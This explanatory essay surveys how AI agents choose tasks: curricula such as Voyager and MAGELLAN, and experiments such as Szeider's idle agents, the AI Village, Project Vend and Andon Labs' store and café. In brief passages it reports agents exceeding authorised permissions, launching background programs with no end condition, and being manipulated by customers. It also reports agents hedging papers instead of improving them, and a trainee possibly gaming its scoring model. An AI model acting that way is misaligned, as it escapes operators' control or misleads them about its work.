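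A house contains far too many possible tasks for a machine to test each one regularly. MAGELLAN instead trains a language model to predict success from the wording of a goal, so practising with the cap on one bottle also changes the prediction for similar bottles. Gaven and colleagues tested it in a text game with 25,000 goals, such as growing a plant or feeding an animal, and 80% of them were impossible. MAGELLAN reached at least 90% success on every kind of possible goal, and no other method did so without experts first sorting the goals into groups. A method given those groups learned faster because it could set aside all the impossible goals at once. The agent was a small model in a simple game, and the researchers advise against generalising the results to real-world learning.

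Learning progress would also be a bad way for a household robot to choose its tasks. Once the robot could fetch the tablets reliably, it would make no further progress on that task and would stop fetching them. The measure is better suited to choosing what to practise when there is no useful work to do.

Amayuelas and colleagues argue that current language-model agents aren't curious even in this limited sense. They say a curious agent predicts how its environment will respond, improves those predictions through interaction, acts where it expects to learn most, and keeps what it learned after the context is gone. In open-ended settings, it must also choose what to investigate. Most language-model agents have fixed weights, so only their sampled outputs and the text they read change. The disagreement is partly about what "curious" means, and the paper leaves open whether a model could learn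 in the required way from its context. But the requirement to act where it expects to learn most does distinguish an agent that picks the most informative experiments from one that tries random ones.

### Voyager and its successors

Voyager, a 2023 agent for the game Minecraft, used a language model's general knowledge to choose tasks and didn't measure learning progress at all. Minecraft sets no fixed goal. Players gather materials and use them to make better tools, from wood to stone, iron and diamond. In *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 worked in a loop:

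1. An automatic curriculum proposed the next task. GPT-4 read the agent's position, health and possessions, along with the tasks it had completed or failed, and suggested something new that shouldn't be too hard.
2. GPT-4 wrote a program for the task, with help from the five most relevant programs in a skill library.
3. The game ran the program and returned errors and other feedback, such as a message that two more planks were needed.
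4. A second copy of GPT-4 judged whether the task was complete. If so, the program joined the library. If not, GPT-4 revised it, and after four failed rounds the curriculum proposed something else.

The library lets skills build on one another. A program for making a stone shovel can reuse one for collecting wood. Similarly, a robot that can already open a cabinet needs less new code to put tablets in it.

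Voyager discovered 63 different items in 160 rounds, 3.3 times as many as the agents it was compared with. Replacing its curriculum with a random one cut the number of items by 93%, since many tasks are impossible before the agent has the right tools. A curriculum written by people also did worse. Removing the check on whether tasks were complete cut the number by 73%, so choosing tasks well depended on knowing which ones had succeeded.

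Voyager also had an easy setting. It received an exact text description of its surroundings, and ready-made software handled its movements. GPT-4 could draw on internet knowledge of the game when suggesting tasks, whereas an agent in a stranger's house would find little online about it. Even so, GPT-4 occasionally proposed impossible tasks, such as making a copper sword, which didn't exist in the game.

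An agent's perception also limits the tasks it can propose. For example, a household agent that couldn't see the stairs wouldn't propose repairing the carpet on them. *VoyagerVision* (2025), which investigates the value of adding images, attributes the Voyager curriculum prompt's focus on collecting resources to its text-only model.

In *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), Google DeepMind's game-playing agent trains on its own attempts at tasks. One Gemini model sets tasks that seem achievable from the current state, and another scores video of each attempt from 0 to 100. Unlike Voyager, whose underlying model never changed, SIMA 2 updates its model using the scored attempts, so it can improve at movements as well as collect programs.

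The team tried this in ASKA, a survival game that the agent hadn't trained on. At first the agent succeeded on less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, but after several rounds of training it passed the threshold on all of them. The scoring model supplied both the training signal and the final scores, so some of that gain could come from learning to do what the model rates highly. A separate test, in which people told the agent what to do, provides better evidence. After practising tasks set by Gemini, the agent got much further through the game than the original agent and built a shelter within an hour.

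Both systems assume that a language model can judge which tasks are worth trying. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a game where players chose which of six potions to learn to make. Most of the models repeated the same choice more than people did, and three of the five favoured easier potions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was closer to human behaviour. This evidence is limited to 2025 models in a small game, but it matters because a curriculum is supposed to keep an agent from repeating tasks it has already succeeded at.

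### Ranking one task against another

An agent under a standing mandate can usually think of more tasks than it has time for. Suppose task $i$ is worth $v_i$ if it succeeds, succeeds with probability $p_i$, costs $c_i$ and takes $t_i$ minutes. With $T$ minutes available, the agent should choose the set of tasks $A$ that maximises

$$\sum_{i \in A} (p_i v_i - c_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in A} t_i \le T.$$

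Researchers in automated planning study a version of this problem as oversubscription planning, where an agent can't achieve all its goals and must decide which to attempt. Here is an afternoon with 90 minutes available, with values and costs in dollars:

| Task | Value today | Chance of success | Cost | Score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch tablets | 40 | 80% | 12 | 20 | 80 |
| Do the laundry | 20 | 95% | 3 | 16 | 50 |
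| Clean the kitchen | 20 | 90% | 4 | 14 | 40 |

Fetching the tablets has the highest score, but it leaves no time for anything else. The laundry and the kitchen together score 30, so the agent should do those and fetch the tablets tomorrow. This is sensible while four tablets remain, because the value of going today is only what the resident would lose by waiting. If she were about to take the last one, that value might rise to 100 and the score to 68, and the agent would fetch the tablets first. The formula doesn't include the harm a failure could cause, so the agent would also have to subtract something for the risk of bringing home the wrong medicine.

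Prices, times and energy use are the easiest numbers to get. The driving service can quote a fare and a travel time, the pharmacist can give a price, and the robot can measure its battery charge. The resident can set a spending limit. *Interleaved Multitask Learning with Energy Modulated Learning Progress* (2025) combines energy consumption with learning progress to decide which task to learn next.

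The chance of success is harder to estimate. The robot can use its record in a familiar shop, but it has none in an unfamiliar town. A predictor like MAGELLAN's could estimate the chance from similar errands, although somebody would have to check its estimates against real outcomes.

Value is the hardest to estimate because no sensor measures it. The resident could state some preferences, and the agent could learn others from the actions she undoes, but few people could say how many clean kitchens would make up for a day without a blood-pressure tablet. The agent often needs only a rough figure. In this example, the errand scores highest whenever its value is above 52.50. But if the doctor has ended the course, the errand's value is zero and it scores −12. Even with a perfect tablet count and the exact fare, the robot would have to ask someone to find out that the course had ended.

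### Whether a machine's aims are its own

Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program learned to play better than he did, argued in 1960 that a machine has no intentions of its own. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or are derived from the programmer's intentions by rules the programmer specified.

The systems above support the argument. Voyager's designers told it to discover "as many diverse things as possible", and SIMA 2's team asked the task setter to favour skills that advance the game. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) set their agents no task in *Is this machine playing?*, but they gave most of them a file describing a curious character. The argument also applies to learning progress, since a designer decided that improvement should count as a reward.

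The usual reply is that human aims also have external origins. Nobody chooses their genes, parents or first language, and a child can't choose its first desires without already having some desire to guide the choice. If an aim isn't your own because it came from outside you, people have no aims of their own. Alan Turing made a related point in 1950 when he answered Ada Lovelace's claim that a computing machine can't originate anything by asking how anyone could be sure that their own original work hadn't simply grown from what others had taught them.

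Samuel's defenders can point out that evolution didn't intend anything, whereas a company chooses a machine's aims for its own purposes and can change them later. They can also point out that people can examine their desires and reject some of them. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought this ability to want different desires was central to being a person.

The point about reflection is weaker than it looks. An agent could review its memory, notice that it keeps tidying a desk whose owner prefers it messy, and change its goals. It would be judging by a standard that came from its training, but people don't form their standards from nothing either. The point about control is stronger. A company that can change an agent's goals bears some responsibility for them, however independently the agent picks its daily tasks.

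A machine could adopt an aim that "no one set" if the phrase means only that nobody intended the aim, because training could produce one by accident. For example, a robot rewarded for keeping counters clear might learn to hide things in drawers, including the tablets. If the phrase rules out every outside cause, then people can't adopt such an aim either. The medicine errand doesn't require an aim that no one set, only an agent that can work out what its mandate implies without instructions for that day.

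## What agents have done when left to choose

Most of the evidence on how agents choose their own tasks comes from software agents that can read files, send messages and spend money. Robots usually fail at something physical before researchers can see them work out what a mandate implies. Since 2025, several groups have given software agents a broad mandate, or no task at all, and recorded what they did.

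An agent can get a bad result by choosing the wrong task or by doing the right one badly. The choice was at fault if the result would still have been bad had the agent done the task perfectly. For example, a household agent chooses badly if it fetches medication that the resident's doctor has already stopped. If the resident does need the medication but the agent reaches the pharmacy after it closes, the agent chose the right task but did it badly.

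### Ten cycles without a task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models from four companies three times each, with ten cycles per run. At the end of each cycle, the agent left itself a note, and the software immediately restarted it with that note and its earlier history. The agent could store memories and send messages to the person hosting the experiment, but it couldn't run code or act on anything outside.

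The agents found something to do in all 18 runs. In seven, the agent set up a project. One agent, using OpenAI's o3, designed a search algorithm based on ant behaviour, in which simulated ants leave trails that repel as well as attract. It wrote code to test the idea and found four bugs by reading through the code. In four other runs, the agent experimented on itself. A Gemini agent, for example, predicted its first action in the next cycle and got it wrong. In the remaining seven, the agent mostly wrote philosophy about its own nature.

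GPT-5 and o3 produced projects in all six of their runs, while Claude Opus 4.1 wrote philosophy in all three of its runs. Szeider thinks these tendencies probably come from training. But each model had only three runs, and the settings allowed little randomness, so a model's runs may have looked alike even if it could easily have done something else.

The agents also had more direction than "no task" suggests. Each agent's prompt described it as "designed for continuous exploration" and included an instruction to choose proactively what to explore, so the agents chose topics within a kind of activity already set for them. The host also influenced some runs. When an Opus agent asked about the "win condition" of their exchange, the host mentioned being mortal, and the agent then wrote about how limits create meaning.

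*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes an agent that sets its own task after reading a user's prompts and feedback. Cloos and colleagues point out that its developers built task generation into the loop as a separate stage. An agent built this way always generates a task, so doing so isn't evidence of initiative, though the content of the task can still be informative.

### Reading the files and leaving them alone

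Szeider's agents had nothing useful to work on. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models realistic work without telling them to do it. Each agent received a folder of public-service records, such as those from a city's budget round or a hospital's staffing plan. The folder contained problems that needed attention, including overdue reviews and gaps in the data, and the researchers could check any answer against the records. The agent had up to 50 turns to read files, write files and run simple programs. Nothing in the folder changed unless the agent changed it.

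Three of the prompts were open-ended, such as "Do what you want." A fourth requested a short summary of the files.

| | Open-ended prompts | Explicit task |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that read the records | 96.9% | 50.0% |
| Runs that produced a document or a self-chosen task | 18.7% | 86.0% |

Most of the agents wrote a file when asked to, but under the open-ended prompts, 80.3% of runs wrote nothing and continued until they hit a limit, often rereading the same files. Having useful work available made little difference. The models produced something in 18.7% of these runs, compared with 16.0% of their earlier runs in an almost empty folder, and the difference could be due to chance.

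A fifth prompt, "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing," is close to what a resident might tell a household agent. With nine of the models, the agent named at least one of the planted problems in 59% of runs but worked on one in only 3.1% of runs. A household agent that behaved this way might notice that only four tablets were left, then count them again instead of dealing with the shortage.

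Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tenth model the researchers used for this prompt, worked on a problem in 87% of its runs. But in 35% of them it wrote a file that contradicted the records, for example by giving a wrong budget figure. It chose tasks much better than the other models did, and its errors were mostly in execution.

Some of the inaction may have been reasonable caution. In 32.4% of the open-ended runs, the agent said it needed an instruction, but the software gave it no way to ask for one. A household agent that asked the resident a question then might be doing its job well. However, in 51.7% of runs the agent wrote nothing and so gave no reason for leaving the files alone.

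The amount an agent produces would be a poor measure of its initiative. Apertus, a small open model, produced something in 90% of its open-ended runs, but in more than half of all its runs it wrote only boilerplate. When the researchers' university used the test to choose an admissions assistant, it picked Mistral Small, one of the least productive models, because none of its files contradicted the records or consisted of boilerplate. Most of the models tested were small or fairly old, and GPT-5 and Astra were not included, so the best agents of late 2026 might act more often.

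### The AI Village

The AI Village, a project of the research initiative AI Digest, runs agents for much longer and lets them use the internet. Each agent gets a computer, a Google workspace and a group chat with the others, according to the project's review of 2025. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports that the project began with four agents working two hours a day and grew to 27 agents working eight hours a day. The organisers usually set a goal that lasts one to three weeks, such as reducing global poverty. Every few weeks, they let each agent choose its own goal.

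During a week in October 2025 when the agents could choose their own goals, they made generative art, news digests and a bot that fetched NASA's picture of the day. According to AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025), they also struggled constantly with what they thought were faults in the platform, but most of these were their own mistakes in using it.

AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025) describes agents spending much of a week in December writing elaborate documentation of supposed bugs, until one of the project's creators reminded them that most were user errors. This was a poor choice of task, since even perfect documentation of those bugs would have been useless, and the agents chose it because they mistook their own errors for bugs. After the reminder, they built more useful things, such as a protocol for managing their memories. Gemini 2.5 Pro, meanwhile, spent two and a half days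 trying to receive a single file.

The free week in February 2026 went better. The agents built a timeline of the Village's history, and AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026) reports that they expanded it from 276 events to 487 in two days. They also found that several uploads they had counted as successful had silently failed, which is a problem of execution.

Later, the agents had the whole internet to choose from but worked on their own bugs, memories and history. That may be because these subjects filled the records they were working from. The accounts are only rough evidence, because AI Digest warns that a language model wrote summaries on its timeline and that they may contain errors.

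Agents have improved more clearly at carrying out tasks than at choosing them. AI Village's review found that models from spring 2025 invented contact lists and gave up easily, while those from the following winter stayed on task and recovered from setbacks. People contributed to the best-known results. With the public active in the chat, the agents raised about $2,000 for charity and brought 23 people to an event in a park. They earned $200 from merchandise and recruited 39 people for an experiment when the chat was closed. Because the goals differed, these figures don't measure how much the public helped. Newer agents raised less money in a 2026 fundraiser than earlier agents had in the first one, but AI Digest's *More capable AI, less money raised* cautions that the world had changed in between and that neither fundraiser was a controlled experiment.

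### A shop in an office

Running a business gives an agent a standing mandate and a number to judge it by. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026) describes the shop as a mini-fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The mandate, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, was to "generate profits" by stocking popular products from wholesalers. The agent, called Claudius, could take notes, search the web, talk to customers on Slack and set prices, while people did the physical work.

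Claudius lost money. Employees talked it into steep discounts and into selling tungsten cubes. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sold online for $15, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It failed to choose a good task when it missed that offer, but selling popular items too cheaply was a good task that it did badly. Many of the product ideas came from customers, so Claudius often chose which requests to accept rather than thinking of products itself.

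In the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius newer tools, including customer-tracking software. Losing weeks became rare, but Anthropic kept changing the setup, so it's impossible to tell from the results which change helped. The Decoder credits better software and "more bureaucracy", and reports that the agent was still vulnerable to manipulation and legal errors. If the added procedures did help, the shop became profitable partly because the agent had less freedom. It was also Anthropic that decided to expand, and had Claudius open shops in New York and London after employees in other cities felt left out.

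A similar machine at the Wall Street Journal went bankrupt after reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

Andon Labs, the company that worked with Anthropic on the shop, also tests models in a simulation called Vending-Bench. In the original version from early 2025, an agent started with $500 and paid $2 a day to keep its vending machine in place. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, though its worst run ended with $476. A person who tried it once finished with $844. In a later version that lasts a simulated year, Gemini 3 Pro averaged about $5,478. The simulation allows fair comparisons between models, but its customers don't ask for tungsten cubes or invent reasons for a discount, as the real shop's customers did.

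### A store and a café

In April 2026, Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna a real store in San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) lists the terms as $100,000, a company credit card and a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Andon Labs told Luna to do whatever it wanted with the space and turn a profit.

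This mandate is much broader than the vending machine's. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), which draws on the New York Times, reports that Luna found contractors, advertised jobs, interviewed applicants, hired two sales assistants for $22 to $24 an hour, wrote a staff handbook and designed a logo. Fortune (2026) explains that each of Andon's businesses has a lead agent that directs others for purchasing, customer messages and logistics. The lead agent hires people for the jobs that a household agent would give to a robot, such as stocking the shelves.

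The store lost money from the start. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, citing Bloomberg, reports an early loss of about $13,000. Luna estimated that the store needed to take in about $500 a day to break even, and rent alone costs about $250. Luna also predicted a profit within three months, but the founders told KTVU that this was unlikely (*New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*). SFGate's account of a September visit, relayed by Slashdot, describes a store with no customers that was still losing money fast.

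The same spring, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports revenue of 44,000 Swedish kronor, or about $4,659, in two weeks. That figure doesn't show whether the café made a profit.

The agents running the two businesses made mistakes both in carrying out sensible tasks and in choosing tasks. Luna's errors in scheduling staff closed the store for several days, and Mona sometimes missed the bakeries' deadlines for ordering bread, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Mona also chose the wrong things to buy. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's report that Mona bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

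The distinction depends partly on how broadly one describes the task. Ordering food was a good idea for a café, but eggs were a poor choice for this one. Luna's order of 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers is also ambiguous, because supplying the staff toilet was reasonable, but Luna bought far too many and then put them on sale in the store.

Hanna Petersson, a member of Andon's technical staff, told the Associated Press that the café's excess orders probably come from a limited context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. She said Mona forgets old orders once they drop out of it (*The barista is human*, The Star, 2026). Luna also forgot an attendance policy it had written. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that a worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that Luna dismissed the worker only after being reminded of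 the policy. But forgetting can't be the whole explanation. An agent can check whether a kitchen has a stove without remembering old orders, and the Vending-Bench researchers found no clear link between when the context filled up and when a run went wrong.

People also do more in these businesses than "run entirely by AI" suggests. Andon Labs legally employs the store's staff and handles personnel matters, such as pay when Luna cancels a shift. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post Luna wrote after sceptics asked for logs, claims that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asks "the Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear. This is weak evidence of Luna's independence because it is the model's own account rather than the logs.

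In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for the store beyond marketing Andon Labs. The founders say they want to measure what agents can do before others deploy them widely. Both could be true. But a company that benefits from publicity has a reason to publish the funniest mistakes and most impressive successes, so the anecdotes show what can happen but not how often.

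### Agents that wake on a schedule

Personal agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source program that people can run on their own computers, stay on between conversations. The software can wake the model at set times to check for messages or go through a list. The timer determines when the agent starts work, and a list the user wrote may determine what it does, although the agent appears to have decided to start by itself.

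*GenericAgent* (2026) describes a test of a research system, also called GenericAgent, that works on its own when the user is away. The agent's only instruction was a message that the user had been gone for more than 30 minutes. It then worked through the night, choosing from built-in routines for checking the system and improving itself. Its rules allowed it to inspect files, write reports, build tools and do reversible maintenance, but not to publish anything or spend money. The agent chose the specific jobs, but its developers had chosen the kinds of job beforehand, much as scientists set the criteria that the Curiosity rover's software uses to pick out interesting rocks.

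*OpenLife* (2026) followed six agents built on OpenClaw in a shared chat. At first they did almost nothing except react to people. Later they reacted more to one another, but they seldom started anything themselves. OpenClaw's default prompt partly explains this, because it included the line "You have no independent goals" and encouraged each agent to stay silent when idle. After the researchers changed the setup, the agents did more, but their activity still wasn't self-sustaining. The researchers blame this on software that didn't support long projects well enough and an outside world that offers agents almost no way to earn money.

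An agent that runs all the time also needs a condition for ending each task. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) tested agents with email, chat and access to files. In response to harmless requests, the agents readily started background programs with no condition for ending, which turned short tasks into permanent ones. They also got stuck in conversations that used up computing resources. Similarly, a household robot asked to check whether the post has arrived could keep walking to the door all night if it never set a condition for success.

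The number of registered agents is weak evidence that agents act on their own initiative. *Agents of Chaos* reports that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, gained 2.6 million registered agents within weeks. However, a person may have set up each account and told the agent to post.

### Research on open questions

Research is a harder test of choice, because a scientist has to decide which experiments are worth doing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, reviewed the results.

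Claude Opus 4.8, running on OpenClaw, worked on each question for six days. It had a computer, web access, $3,000 of credit for using models and further credit for graphics processors. People stepped in three times: to fix a bug in the software, to extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and to ask for a clearer rewrite.

The researchers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. But the agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed machines that crashed and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers had surveyed twelve collaborators beforehand. Eleven answered a question about whether the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, and nine expected that they would.

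The main failures were in choosing what to do. One agent planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after 5 hours. Both agents began with their most ambitious ideas, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and dropped them when the tests failed. This pushed them towards their weakest ideas. One agent tried a few ways to detect a change in data and concluded that no method of that kind would work. Even if run perfectly, those few tests could not have supported that conclusion.

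The agents could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds and raised many of the problems that the human experts raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of designing better experiments, and they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. This failure differs from HumanCLAW's, where the planner often misjudged whether it had succeeded, because these agents had reports that their papers weren't good enough and still didn't change direction. The reviewer may not have been a reliable guide, though, since it never saw a good paper and might have rejected one too.

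Some errors were simply poor execution. Both papers ran past the conference's nine-page limit, and the authors found the writing very hard to follow.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also had their own preferred answers and knew they were reading an AI's work. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software had similar results, which makes it less likely that OpenClaw was the problem. Neither test used Astra.

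AI companies make larger claims about their own research. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and still set the company's research priorities. The same month, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Both claims are self-reported, and Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work, so rating errors could affect its figure.

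These claims are compatible with what Kirgis and colleagues found. OpenAI's definition covers clearly specified work, the kind that agents in the Kirgis study did best. Anthropic's figure is harder to interpret, because an agent could lead a project by organising every experiment even if a person chose the question.

### How much of the choice came from the agent

The cases differ in what people supplied and in what set the agent to work.

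| Case | What people supplied | What started the work | Level of choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szeider's agents | An invitation to explore | Software that restarted each cycle | Creating tasks |
| Public-service files | Records and an open prompt | The prompt | Creating tasks, in a minority of runs |
| AI Village, free weeks | An invitation to pick a goal | A message from the organisers | Creating tasks |
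| Project Vend, the store and the café | A business and an instruction to run it | The mandate, then customers, staff and suppliers | Creating tasks |
| *GenericAgent* | Routines and limits | The user's absence | Between ordering a list and creating tasks |
| Kirgis and colleagues' agents | A question and a standard for the paper | The prompt | Choosing steps |
| OpenAI's research intern | Defined tasks and priorities | Staff | Choosing steps |

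None of these agents clearly adopted an aim that its instructions didn't imply. Some agents in 2026 acted beyond what their operators had authorised, but that doesn't mean they had adopted a new aim, since an agent can exceed its permissions while pursuing the task it was given.

Something outside the agent started the work in every case. An agent can still choose its own task if the trigger doesn't determine it, just as a shop manager woken by an alarm clock still decides what to do that day. Restarting Szeider's agents left them free to choose a topic. A customer who asks for a tungsten cube has proposed the task, and the agent only has to accept or refuse. The organiser's reminder in the AI Village falls in between, since it ended one bad project but didn't specify the next.

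The public-service study gives the best evidence of how much the prompt contributes, because it kept the records and software fixed. Asking for one short summary raised the share of runs that produced something from 18.7% to 86.0%. But with the same open-ended prompts and the same files, that share ranged from 0% for one model to 90% for another, a difference that must have come mostly from the models.
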